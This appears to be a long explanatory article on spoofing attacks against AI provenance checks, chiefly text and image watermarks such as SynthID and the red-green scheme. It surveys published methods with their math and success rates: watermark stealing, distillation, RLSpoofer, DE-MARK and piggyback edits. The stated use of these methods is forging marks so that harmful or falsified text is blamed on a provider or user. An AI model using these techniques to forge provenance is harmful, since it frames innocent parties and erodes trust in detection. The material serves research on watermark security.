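# Spoofing attacks on watermarks, fingerprints and other provenance checks

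## What is a provenance check, and what does it mean to spoof one?

A provenance check is a test of which model, person, device or other source an item came from. The item may be a text, a picture, a recording, a dataset or an AI model. In October 2026 Google opened a public website where anyone with an account can upload a file and check it for SynthID, the invisible mark that Google puts into AI-generated media. Google counts more than 100 billion marked images and videos and about a million checks a day, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just launched a free AI detector for music, videos, and images*. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn et al., 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI content, cites two laws that promote such checks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their models' output in a machine-readable format, and a California act requires them to publish detection tools.

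Spoofing, which much of the literature calls forgery, means making a provenance check accept an item as coming from a source that did not produce it. People may then blame a company for text its model never produced, dismiss a real photograph as AI output, or train a model on poisoned data. The spoofer's method depends on the evidence the check uses.

### Four kinds of evidence

A watermark is a hidden signal that somebody deliberately puts into content or into a model. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to the thirteenth century, when papermakers worked thin wire patterns into their moulds so that each sheet showed which mill it came from, and by the eighteenth century banknote printers relied on it against counterfeiters. Holding a banknote up to the light is a watermark check, and so is uploading a picture to the SynthID site, where a program called the detector checks for the signal.

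A fingerprint is a characteristic trace or response that identifies a model or device without anyone having added it to each output. A detective uses one when matching a letter to a typewriter with a chipped "e", as did people who spotted AI pictures by their malformed hands. The main advantage of fingerprints is that they need no cooperation from the model's maker, but the easily spotted ones fade as models improve. Zhao and colleagues observe that the crude clues have largely disappeared and that OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text because of its low accuracy.

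A manifest is a signed record of an item's origin and edits, attached to the file. A news photograph's manifest may list the camera, the date and each alteration, with a digital signature that the viewer's software verifies. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Manifests are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the picture rather than in it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, that software often strips such metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose.

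Some checks rely on a trusted source instead of examining the item itself. People do this when they install a banking app from the official store and not from a link in a message, and engineers do it when they download a dataset from the address its makers published. A checker can also look an item up in a provider's log of everything its model has produced. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, an early study of spoofing attacks (2023), describes how an attacker can spoof even this lookup by getting the model to reword a person's essay. The log then contains a near copy, so the lookup flags the original essay as machine-written.

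### Detection and attribution

People often confuse detection, which is determining whether an AI made an item, with attribution, which is determining which model, or which user of that model, made it. Gowal and colleagues insist on the distinction because even a perfect detector usually wouldn't identify the specific origin. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) calls attribution the harder problem because the checker has to distinguish one origin from every other.

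A watermark can support attribution if it carries a payload, a string of bits that stands for a model, a customer or a single user. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, far more than needed to number every person alive. But the whole string has to survive compression and cropping, and Gowal and colleagues report that the chance of reading every bit correctly generally falls as the payload grows. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) considers strong personal watermarks much less realistic in text than in images or video, because a text generator has too few free choices in which to hide them.

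Attributing text to individual users also creates more chances for error. Suppose each user has a separate secret key, the private value that determines a watermark's pattern, and the detector tries every key. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that an unmarked text triggers at least one of *r* independent keys as $1-(1-\alpha)^r$, where α is the share of unmarked texts that a single key wrongly flags. If α is one in a thousand and there are a thousand users, that probability is 63%. To keep it at 1% with a million users, α would have to be about one in a hundred million.

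### Spoofing and scrubbing

Scrubbing is the opposite of spoofing. It removes a watermark so that the check misses an item that did come from the source. For example, a student might have a chatbot's essay reworded until the detector no longer flags it. Researchers have studied scrubbing much more than spoofing, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that most attacks try to remove the watermark.

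A scrub leaves the checker with no evidence, while a spoof leaves it with false evidence that it may act on. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) makes this point about large text collections, where a forged mark counts as a record of origin for everyone who later uses the data.

Spoofing and scrubbing use closely related techniques, though. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) studied watermark stealing, which means estimating a watermark's secret rules from many watermarked outputs. Their program scores each candidate word by how likely it is to strengthen the watermark. It favours high-scoring words when spoofing, and flips the sign of the scores to avoid those words when scrubbing.

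### Who spoofs, and why

Researchers most often discuss spoofing as a way to discredit a provider. Aremu and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses a freely available model to write text that denies historical events or promotes violence, then adds a company's watermark. The company appears to be the author and faces legal trouble as a result. The same attack can incriminate a person if the watermark identifies a client, a possibility Jovanović and colleagues raise for watermarks that embed customer numbers.

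Someone may also want to pass off a real photograph as AI output, for instance because it shows something embarrassing. *Semantic Watermarks for AI Image Recognition Can Be Easily Manipulated*, a 2025 press release from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how the university's researchers transferred a watermark from a generated picture onto real ones. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) predicts that such attacks would destroy public trust in watermark detectors even if the detectors performed well on everything else. This prediction may be overstated, but its reasoning is sound, because if a watermark can be added to any image, a guilty person can claim that a real photograph of their wrongdoing is AI-generated.

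Other spoofers want to claim or profit from other people's work. *MetaSeal* (2025), a proposal for protecting image attribution, lists attackers who claim authorship of pictures they did not make and others who sell fakes of an artist's work under a valid mark. The equivalent for models is a false claim, in which someone uses prepared evidence to assert dishonestly that another party's model is a copy of their own. Some spoofers want to get data past a filter. A developer who accepts training data only from approved sources will accept poisoned data that appears to come from one of them. Forgery can also make a filter reject good data. Developers may use watermarks to keep AI text out of their training data, so a forged watermark could get good human writing thrown out.

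These motives come mostly from researchers' threat models, which are their assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* offers an everyday precedent, the User-Agent string, a line of text that a web browser sends to identify itself to a site. Browsers have long imitated other browsers' strings, often just so that sites would serve them the full page. A system that treats one label better than another can therefore give even people with no malicious intent a reason to forge a provenance signal.

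### How a detector decides

A watermark detector computes a score for an item and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks on text watermarks, writes this rule as $S_\xi(x) \ge \tau$, where *x* is the text, ξ the secret key, *S* the score and τ the threshold. Ordinary, unforged items sometimes score high by chance, and the share of them that the detector wrongly flags is the false positive rate.

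Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, give the best-known example, a watermark that nudges the model at each step towards a secretly chosen "green" part of its vocabulary. The detector counts the green tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the length of the text and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Take γ as one half and a text of 200 tokens. An ordinary writer uses about 100 green tokens. With the threshold at *z* = 4, the detector flags anything above 128, which happens by luck about 3 times in 100,000. Watermarked texts of that length contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

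Image detectors rarely have such a formula, so their makers calibrate them. Gowal and colleagues run the detector on a held-out set of *n* unmarked pictures and count how many score at least as high as the picture being tested. They add one to that count and divide by *n* + 1 to get a p-value. If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, the p-value is 0.0005, and a detector with a target false-positive rate of one in a thousand flags the picture.

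A lower threshold catches more marked pictures that someone has cropped or compressed, but it also flags more unmarked ones. Searching for a mark does not eliminate false positives, although Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reasoned that it should. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found five photographs from politicians' accounts that Google's public tool described as made or edited with AI, although the people behind the accounts insisted that they had used none. Google changed all five verdicts to "Unsure", and a spokesperson explained that checking pictures without any prior suspicion raises the odds of a false positive. If a detector wrongly flagged one unmarked item in a thousand (an illustrative figure, not one that Google has given for its tool), a million checks of unmarked items would produce a thousand false alarms.

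A real photograph can also set off the detector because its owner edited it with AI. Mynavi News' *自分が撮影した写真なのに「SynthID」が検出されました!?* (2026), a Japanese column for iPhone owners, explains that since iOS 27.2 the phone's photo app embeds SynthID when the owner uses AI to shift the viewpoint of a picture or extend it beyond its edges. Plain cropping doesn't add the watermark. So a flagged photograph may be a false positive or a real picture with a genuine watermark, and neither involves a spoofer.

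### Why the false positive rate does not cover forgeries

Every false positive rate holds only for items that nobody built to pass the check. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector tests the null hypothesis that somebody produced the text "with no knowledge of the red list rule", where the red list is the set of tokens that are not green. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) formally limits its bound on false positives to text that is independent of the key. A rate calibrated on unmarked pictures has the same restriction, because nobody built those pictures to pass. A forger's item depends on the key through whatever the forger has learned about it, so the calculated rate does not apply.

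By the formula above, a forger needs only a rough estimate of which tokens are green. If the estimate is right 70% of the time, a 200-token text chosen with it has about 140 green tokens, which gives *z* = 5.7. If the errors are independent, about 96% of such texts pass the threshold of 4. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false positives by a factor of roughly a hundred, to about 3 in 10 million, but around three quarters of the forgeries still pass. Longer texts are easier to forge, because at 1,000 tokens a little over 56% green is enough to reach the threshold of 4.

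Aremu and colleagues distinguish α, the error rate that the provider calibrates, from *p*, the detection rate that an attacker causes. In their experiments on single-key detectors with a target error rate of 1%, attackers succeeded in up to 87% of attempts to forge harmful text.

The false positive rate limits how well blind guessing works. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, calculates that an attacker would have to try about a thousand random keys before one passed if one wrong key in a thousand reaches the threshold, and about a billion if one in a billion does. A low rate therefore protects against an attacker who knows nothing about the key, but few forgers start with no knowledge of it.

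Forgery rates vary between watermarks. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) ran several forgers against several text watermarks and found that those which derive their pattern from the previous few tokens were almost never forged, while those with a stable pattern were forged most of the time. But Jovanović and colleagues spoofed a watermark of the first, supposedly safer type with over 80% success. The difference in attacks probably explains much of this discrepancy, so a forgery rate applies to a particular combination of watermark and attacker.

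### What the attacker has to work with

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the watermark works and lacks only the key. This assumption, called Kerckhoffs' principle, is standard in cryptography and sensible because methods leak or appear in papers. Attackers differ in what else they can access.

The least demanding attacks need only sample outputs. The Bochum researchers needed a single watermarked image to forge semantic watermarks, which are embedded in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image. Forging text watermarks takes more samples, and one of Aremu and colleagues' attackers trained on 10,000.

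An attacker who can query the model can collect such samples on any subject. Jovanović and colleagues estimated that stealing a text watermark would cost under $50 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, even for an attacker with no access to the detector. If the service also reveals the probabilities behind each word, the attacker can probe the watermark's rules more directly. Li and colleagues tested one such attack, DE-MARK, and the detector accepted 98–100% of its forgeries. The figure fell to 47–64% when they also considered text quality, because much of the accepted text was not very good.

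An attacker who can query the detector can test forgeries and discard the failures. If only one forgery in ten passes, the attacker needs about ten tries on average. A detector that returned its exact score would help the attacker far more, because the scores directly expose the green and red lists. Jovanović and colleagues left that case out of their study for this reason. According to Engadget, Google limits users of the SynthID site to around ten checks a day, reportedly to stop them from using the results to work out how to remove the mark. The limit also hinders forgers, at least those with only one account.

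A proxy model is one the attacker controls and uses in place of the model being imitated. It helps because the provider's own model will usually refuse to write the incriminating text. *DITTO* (2025) trains a proxy on the watermarked outputs of a victim model until the proxy reproduces the watermark in whatever it writes, including fake news. For images, an attacker can train a stand-in for the detector, test small changes to a picture as often as needed until the stand-in is fooled, and then try the result on the real detector. Such changes often carry over from one model to another.

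An attacker who has the key can run the genuine marking procedure on any content without having to estimate anything, and the detector cannot distinguish the result from the provider's own. Keys are harder to guard than they may seem because the generator and the detector use the same one in most current schemes, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out. A provider that distributes such a detector for others to run on their own machines risks giving them the key, and with it the ability to forge the mark.

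## How can someone forge a text watermark without the secret key?

A forger doesn't need the secret key if they can work out roughly which words it makes the model favour. Most research on forging text watermarks attacks the red-green watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues or one of its variants. These watermarks make the model favour the same words whenever the context is the same, so anyone who collects enough of the model's output can measure the preference.

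### How the red-green watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from those probabilities. The watermark changes the logits before the conversion.

The program turns the previous token into a number with a fixed function called a hash and combines that number with the secret key. The result seeds a pseudorandom generator, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The generator splits the vocabulary into the green and red lists, with a share γ of the tokens on the green one. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token. If δ is 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one, so if green tokens would have had 25% of the total probability, they now have 71%.

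The nudge has little effect when the next word is almost certain. If a red token had a 99% probability before the nudge, the model would still choose it at least 93% of the time, so the watermark rarely changes a name or a date.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the previous token and counts the green tokens. The *z*-score is how far that count exceeds the number expected by chance, measured in standard deviations.

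In a 200-token text where a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary writer uses about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A detector with a threshold of *z* = 4 therefore flags the text once it has 75 green tokens, and a forger who reaches 90 scores about 6.5. To reach 75 on average, a forger only needs to place a green token in one position out of six and leave the other five to chance.

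Forgery is possible because the green list after a given token stays the same as long as the key does. If "mild" is green after "was", it is green there in every answer the model writes for every customer. Over thousands of answers, "was mild" turns up more often than it would without the watermark.

### Watermark stealing

Jovanović and colleagues report that the researchers who first forged this watermark queried a small model and then wrote their text by hand. Watermark stealing automates the forgery by comparing watermarked text with ordinary text. Jovanović and colleagues collected the watermarked text by sending 30,000 prompts to the watermarked model, which would have cost about $42. An attacker can get the ordinary text by having their own unwatermarked model answer the same prompts.

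The program then compares how often each token follows a given context in the two collections. Suppose that after "the weather was" the watermarked model writes "mild" 6% of the time and the ordinary model 3%. The ratio *r* is 2, and the program converts it into a score:

$$s = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\min(r,\,2) & \text{if } r \ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Mild" gets the maximum score of 1. A token that is 1.5 times as common in the watermarked text gets 0.75, and one that is less common in it gets 0. Capping the ratio at 2 keeps a few extreme values from dominating.

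The attack mainly targeted SelfHash, a variant that Kirchenbauer and colleagues later recommended and that researchers had considered safe from spoofing. SelfHash seeds the lists from the previous three tokens and the candidate token. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows about a trillion three-token contexts, but 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens contain at most 24 million tokens, so the attacker will never see most contexts.

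Jovanović and colleagues got around this by exploiting how SelfHash computes its seed, which depends on the candidate and on whichever of the four tokens has the lowest hash value. If "of" has a very low hash, nearly the same tokens are green whenever "of" is among the last three, whatever the other two are. The attacker can therefore count all those cases together.

The attacker doesn't know the hash values but can infer which context token dominates. The attacker's program compares the scores for each single token with the scores for pairs of tokens, and picks the token whose scores are most similar to those for the pairs. It then adds the score for the full context, half the score for the dominant token, and a quarter of a score that ignores context. Without the last two, average success fell from around 80% to below 50%.

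To forge a text, the attacker has their own model write it and raises each candidate token's logit in proportion to its score. The provider adds the watermark in a similar way, but uses the true green list instead of estimated scores. Forging needs no further queries to the watermarked model, so one round of queries lets the attacker forge as many texts as they like.

Jovanović and colleagues tested this on watermarked Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with Mistral 7B, a different model, as the forger. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. They counted a forgery as successful only if it passed a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. By that measure, 80–86% of forgeries succeeded against the SelfHash watermark. With other models as the forger, the success rate ranged from 55% to 95%.

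The results for harmful requests are more worrying for a provider because they show that a model's refusals don't protect its maker from blame. The 13-billion-parameter Llama refused every harmful request, while Mistral refused 4%. The attacker had learned the watermark entirely from harmless answers about news, yet 83–87% of the forged answers to harmful requests succeeded. The attack can also add the watermark to an existing text by rewording it with a paraphrasing model, and at least 74% of the reworded texts passed.

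### Why a longer context helps, and what it costs

If a watermark uses a single fixed green list, the forger has only one list to estimate. If the list depends on the previous token, there is one list for each token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, 24 million tokens of output provide an average of 2,400 observations per list. If the list depends jointly on three tokens, the average falls to nearly zero, but forgery is still possible because some phrases are common enough to give useful counts.

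Jovanović and colleagues tested KGW2-SUM, a variant that adds up the hashes of the previous three tokens. All three affect the seed, so no single token dominates and pooling doesn't work. The attack succeeded 54–77% of the time, compared with 82–96% for the original scheme with a one-token context. This comparison somewhat overstates the protection a longer context gives, because part of the attack was specific to SelfHash. Even 54% is hundreds of times the detector's nominal false positive rate.

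The longer context also makes the watermark easier to scrub. Changing one word alters the lists at the next three positions as well, so each edit damages more of the watermark. An ordinary paraphrasing model, with no stolen information, removed the KGW2-SUM watermark from 71–92% of long texts but removed SelfHash from at most 3%.

How easily a watermark can be forged depends partly on whether the earlier tokens determine the seed jointly. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of the red-green watermark that take the seed from a single token one, two, three or four places back. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a forged text gets a higher detector score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 means that the forgery achieved nothing. When the forger looked at the right position, the AUC was above 0.99 at one, two and three places back, so distance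 alone gave no protection in those cases.

When the seed came from the token four places back, the best result was about 0.62, but only because the attack searched no more than three tokens back, and an attacker could search further. A design that takes the seed from one distant token therefore relies on keeping that token's position secret, and a forger has only a few positions to try.

### Adapting the attack to an unknown design

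Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive stealing, an attack for someone who lacks the key and also doesn't know which of the preceding tokens determine the green list. The usual assumption is that the attacker lacks only the key. Each of three preceding tokens either matters or doesn't, which gives 2³ = 8 hypotheses. The program builds a separate table of scores for each hypothesis, using the same frequency ratios as ordinary watermark stealing.

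It then chooses again among the eight tables for every token it generates. It takes the candidates that the attacker's model ranks as most likely and checks how common each one was after the same context in the watermarked text. It uses the table that puts the largest share of its weight on the common ones. Averaged over six versions of the red-green watermark, this gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a simple average of all eight tables and 0.82 for the best single table.

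For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 watermarked texts each from OPT-2.7B and Llama 3 8B and forged 200-token texts with Qwen2.5-7B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector accepted 36–48% of the red-green texts forged with adaptive stealing and 6–19% of those forged with the older stealing method. Adaptive stealing also needed only 2,000 watermarked texts to match what the older method achieved with 10,000. But it takes about 1.6 times as long to write a text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it damages text quality relatively badly, which their acceptance rates don't account for.

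### Training a model on watermarked text

Counting tokens requires some idea of how the watermark works. An attacker without that knowledge can instead train a model on watermarked text so that it learns the pattern.

A student model inherits the watermark because training adjusts it, at each position in the training text, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In watermarked text, those tokens come from probabilities the watermark has altered, so the student predicts them best by reproducing the alteration. If the word "mild" appears often, the student learns to use it often, whether the original model or the watermark made it likely. Researchers call this effect radioactivity, and some had earlier proposed using it to catch people who train on a company's outputs without permission.

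Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that an attacker could forge a watermark by training a model on watermarked text. They had Llama 2 7B write 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each and trained another copy of the model on them. That copy then produced watermarked text by ordinary sampling, without any watermarking program. They also demonstrated the attack on an instruction-following chat model.

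In tests of three watermark families, how easy a watermark was to learn depended largely on how much it distorted the model's choices. Training reproduced high-distortion watermarks with median p-values below 0.0001, so unmarked text would rarely score as high. Low-distortion watermarks took more data to learn, and the learned marks were weaker, though still stronger than chance.

One of the three, a scheme by Scott Aaronson, has no green list. The key and the previous few tokens determine a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the model picks the candidate with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where *p* is its ordinary probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token's probability is unchanged. But with a single key, the model makes the same choice whenever the same few tokens and probabilities recur, and a student model can learn this pattern.

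Further training on ordinary text removes the inherited watermark, but a forger has no reason to do that training. Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks to detect machine-written text, not to attribute it to a particular model.

### DITTO

Training alone often reproduces the watermark only weakly, so *DITTO* adds a step to strengthen it. The attacker trains a student model on 10,000 outputs of the watermarked model and keeps an untrained copy of the student. The attacker then runs both on the same text and subtracts the untrained copy's logits from the trained student's.

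The difference at any one position reflects both the watermark and whatever the student model learned about the topic. Averaging over many positions is meant to cancel the effects of topic and leave those of the watermark. The program computes one average over all contexts and another for each short sequence of preceding tokens, giving more weight to common sequences. It combines these averages, multiplies the result by a strength setting, and adds it to the untrained model's logits as that model generates text.

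In the main tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama imitated an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama imitated the 3-billion one. With the detector set to a false positive rate of 1%, it accepted 70–99% of the forged red-green texts. When the imitating model was trained without the extra step, the detector accepted 34–93%. Some forgeries carried a stronger watermark than genuine watermarked text, because the attacker can set the strength higher than the provider does. The attack also worked across model families. The detector accepted 43–55% of forgeries when small Llama models imitated GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B.

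These figures need correcting because the detector's actual error rate was higher than its nominal 1%. At that setting, it flagged 8–14% of texts from the small models before any attack. The stronger results are far above that baseline, but less extreme than they look against a 1% rate.

*DITTO* also reports that an attacker can increase the strength without a steady loss of quality. It measures quality by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model, but Gu and colleagues point out that repetitive text also gets a good perplexity. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested meaning directly by having *DITTO* reword existing texts. The detector for one relative of the red-green watermark accepted 94% of the rewordings, but only 56% both passed and kept the original meaning. On the red-green watermark itself, plain training outperformed *DITTO* with all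 five attacker models when rewordings also had to keep the meaning.

### Forging with a hundred examples

Huang and colleagues propose RLSpoofer, an attack that trains a model to reword any text so that it carries the watermark and keeps its meaning. The training uses 100 examples, each pairing an unwatermarked text with a watermarked model's rewording of it.

A hundred examples are too few to learn from by imitation. Models trained that way forged almost nothing, with success rates of 0–0.25%. RLSpoofer gets more out of each example with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. The reward for each token *x* is

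$$r = c\,\log\frac{P_{\text{wm}}(x)}{P_{\text{h}}(x)},\qquad c = 1-\max_{y} P_{\text{h}}(y).$$

Here $P_{\text{h}}$ is the probability of a token in an ordinary rewording and $P_{\text{wm}}$ is its probability in a watermarked one. The attacker can't observe either, so they estimate both with their own small model. They estimate $P_{\text{h}}$ by giving the model the original text and $P_{\text{wm}}$ by giving it the watermarked rewording. A token gets a higher score if the watermarked rewording makes it more likely.

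The factor *c* measures how much choice the writer has at that point. If the next token is a year and the ordinary model gives it a probability of 98%, *c* is 0.02. If the next token is an adjective and the most likely one has a probability of 30%, *c* is 0.7, so the same evidence counts 35 times as much. The model therefore learns to put the watermark into words that it can swap without changing the meaning. When Huang and colleagues gave every position equal weight, the success rate against one watermark fell from 56.5% to 35.5%. A second reward compares the meaning of the whole rewording with both the original and the watermarked version, and uses the worse match.

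The tests covered five attacker models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters against six watermarks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 texts for each watermark. On the four red-green watermarks, 52–58% of the rewordings by the strongest attacker, Qwen3-4B, passed the detector and kept the meaning. Training it took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors.

RLSpoofer's main advantage is that it needs less data. Against the original red-green watermark, plain training on 10,000 pairs did about as well with Qwen3-4B (57% against RLSpoofer's 58%) and better with two of the other attacker models. But RLSpoofer needs only 100 examples, so few that a limit on queries would hardly hinder an attacker.

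RLSpoofer's highest success rate is also its least stable. With 100 training examples, it forged PF, a watermark that leaves token probabilities unchanged on average, 62% of the time, compared with 6% for plain training. The rate was only 21% with 50 examples and 25% with 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that PF's subtle signal becomes harder to capture with more data. The sharp peak at 100 examples may also be partly due to luck.

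A model trained to forge SWEET, a red-green variant, also forged PF 47% of the time, even though PF chooses tokens in a different way. A model trained to forge PF forged SWEET 0.25% of the time. Learning SWEET's lists shouldn't help a model forge PF, so some of the PF forgeries may have passed because of a general feature of the reworded text.

### How much the attacker's access matters

In their comparison framework, MarkSec, Li and colleagues sort five stealing methods by whether the attacker must query the model during the attack, know the original prompts or see token probabilities. They classify only two of the five as supporting forgery. The stealing attack of Jovanović and colleagues has none of these three requirements once the attacker has a collection of watermarked text, while DE-MARK has all three.

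DE-MARK sends prompts designed to make the model choose among particular tokens and observes which ones the watermark favours, rather than waiting for useful phrases to appear. Li and colleagues tested both attacks on the red-green watermark, forging 100 texts per attack in each of four settings, with one or three tokens of context and a quarter or half of the vocabulary green. DE-MARK's acceptance rate stayed near-perfect even with three tokens of context, while the detector accepted at most 1% of the older attack's forgeries.

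That last figure is very far from the success of over 80% that Jovanović and colleagues reported. Other groups also got much less out of the attack than its inventors did:

| Who ran the stealing attack | Intended false positive rate | Red-green forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | 0.1% | 82–96%, after excluding poor texts |
| *DITTO* | 1% | 10–42% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1% | 6–19% |
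| Li and colleagues | 1% | 0–1% |

Shorter texts explain only a little of the gap. The score grows with the square root of the length, so lengthening the 200-token forgeries of Zhang and colleagues to 450 tokens would raise their average *z* from about 1.3 to about 2, still well short of 4. Fewer samples don't explain the gap well either, because Jovanović and colleagues found that 10,000 queries gave nearly the same success as 30,000. The watermark's strength and the attack's tuning probably matter more. Researchers seldom tune a baseline attack as carefully as its inventors did.

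The rate of over 80% is therefore best read as what a skilled attacker can achieve, and a provider should still plan for that attacker. DE-MARK and training on outputs also break the red-green watermark in other ways, so the evidence that it is vulnerable doesn't depend on this one experiment.

Hiding token probabilities from customers provides only limited protection against forgery. *DITTO*'s comparison included a version of DE-MARK that estimates the probabilities by requesting many answers and counting how often each token appears. Its forgeries passed 82–96% of the time at the 1% setting, compared with 89–96% for the version that reads the probabilities directly. Piggyback spoofing, which changes a few words of genuine output, requires even less access but gives the attacker far less control over what the text says.

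### Which watermarks resist

SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, chooses each token through a tournament instead of using a green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and compares them in pairs, using random scores derived from the key. The winner of the tournament becomes the next token. Because the candidates come from the model's own distribution, the watermark can leave the average probabilities nearly unchanged, so a forger learns less about it by counting tokens.

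SynthID resisted adaptive stealing better than the other watermarks Zhang and colleagues tested. With OPT-2.7B and Llama 3 8B as the watermarked models, the detector accepted 4–13% of forged SynthID texts at a false positive rate of 1%. For Unbiased, another watermark that tries to preserve the model's probabilities, the acceptance rate was 18–20%.

*DITTO* did much better against SynthID-Text on creative writing than on book reports. With Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B as the watermarked models, the detector accepted 84–89% of forged answers to creative-writing prompts at the 1% setting. It accepted 13% and 6% of forged book reports, and it had already flagged 9% and 7% of reports from the same small models before the attack. The students had trained on answers from the collection that also supplied the creative-writing prompts, so they may have learned the watermark only for phrases common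 in such answers. The book-report results don't fit *DITTO*'s claim that it can imitate watermarks universally. Still, an attacker could presumably train on the kind of text they want to forge, such as news.

PMark, which works on the meaning of sentences instead of on individual tokens, resisted RLSpoofer best. The attack succeeded 30–36% of the time across the five attacker models. These rates may overstate how well it works, because plain training scored 20–23% against PMark with rewordings that stayed very close to the originals. That score varied little across models of different sizes and families, so it seems more likely that the detector often accepts ordinary rewordings than that the models forged the watermark.

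In all of these experiments, researchers attacked open models of at most 20 billion parameters that they had watermarked themselves. Google's service runs SynthID-Text on larger models, with a key and settings that outsiders don't know. Larger models don't obviously make the watermark harder to forge, since the pattern comes from the key. Unknown settings do make forgery harder. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, forgery worked better when the attacker guessed the settings correctly, but an attacker who can collect enough text can try many guesses.

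## Can genuine watermarked text be altered and still pass?

Genuine watermarked text can be altered and still pass, because a watermark that survives editing also survives edits that reverse the meaning. An attacker who starts from a genuine answer doesn't need to know anything about the green list or the watermark's settings, since the provider's model has already added the watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this piggyback spoofing.

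Providers want watermarks to survive editing so that nobody can scrub them by changing a few words. Pang and colleagues define this robustness formally. If the detector accepts a text *x*, then for every text *x′* within *k* edits of it,

$$\Pr[S(x')<\tau]<\beta,$$

where *S* is the detector's score, τ its threshold and β a small probability. The definition counts edits but ignores what they do to the meaning. A watermark that satisfies it will therefore protect a falsified text as reliably as a corrected one.

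### How many words an attacker can change

Suppose a 200-token text has 99 green tokens under a red-green watermark that makes a quarter of the vocabulary green. Chance would give about 50, so the *z*-score is 8. Each green list depends on the previous token, so an isolated replacement randomises two positions. The new token is green only by chance, and the next token is checked against a different list.

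The chance that each of those positions is green falls from 49.5% to 25%, so a replacement removes about half a green token on average. Fifty replacements leave about 74.5 green tokens and a *z*-score of 4.0. The attacker can therefore change a quarter of the text and still have roughly even odds of passing a threshold of 4.

An attacker may need to insert only one "not", which lowers the expected score from 8 to about 7.9. The scores of genuine texts of this length differ by about a point, so no threshold could separate the altered text from an untouched one.

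Adding text can be even cheaper than replacing it. For Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list, Pang and colleagues show that the expected score stays at or above the threshold *T* as long as

$$\frac{s}{l}\le\frac{z^2-T^2}{T^2},$$

where *l* is the original length and *s* the number of added tokens. With *z* = 8 and *T* = 4, the right-hand side is 3, so an attacker could add 600 tokens to the 200 genuine ones. Nearly the same bound applies when the list depends on the previous token, provided the attacker adds the words in one block, because the block disturbs at most one genuine token. A detector that scored each passage separately would have a better chance of noticing such a block, but it still wouldn't notice a "not".

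### What the experiments found

Pang and colleagues attacked the original red-green watermark, Unigram and Exp, an extension of Aaronson's scheme. They used 500 prompts and two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. In one test, they inserted toxic words at random positions to see how many they could add before detection failed. With Llama, the median was over 20% of the original length for all three watermarks, or 40 words in a 200-token text. OpenAI's moderation model then rated the texts as policy violations with a median confidence above 0.8, up from about 0.01 before the attack.

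The other test is more realistic, because randomly placed words make clumsy forgeries. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each red-green text and make it false or opposite in meaning. About 94% of the edited texts still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either false or opposite in meaning. They put the overall success rate above 90%, but if the two rates are independent, about 87% of the edits met both criteria.

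One of the watermarked texts described ENIAC, an early electronic computer, as 1,000 times faster than any other calculator of its time. GPT-4 changed "faster" to "slower", "70 years" of computer use to "700", and the year 1945 to 1445. The watermark score fell from 4.93 to 4.36, still above the detection threshold.

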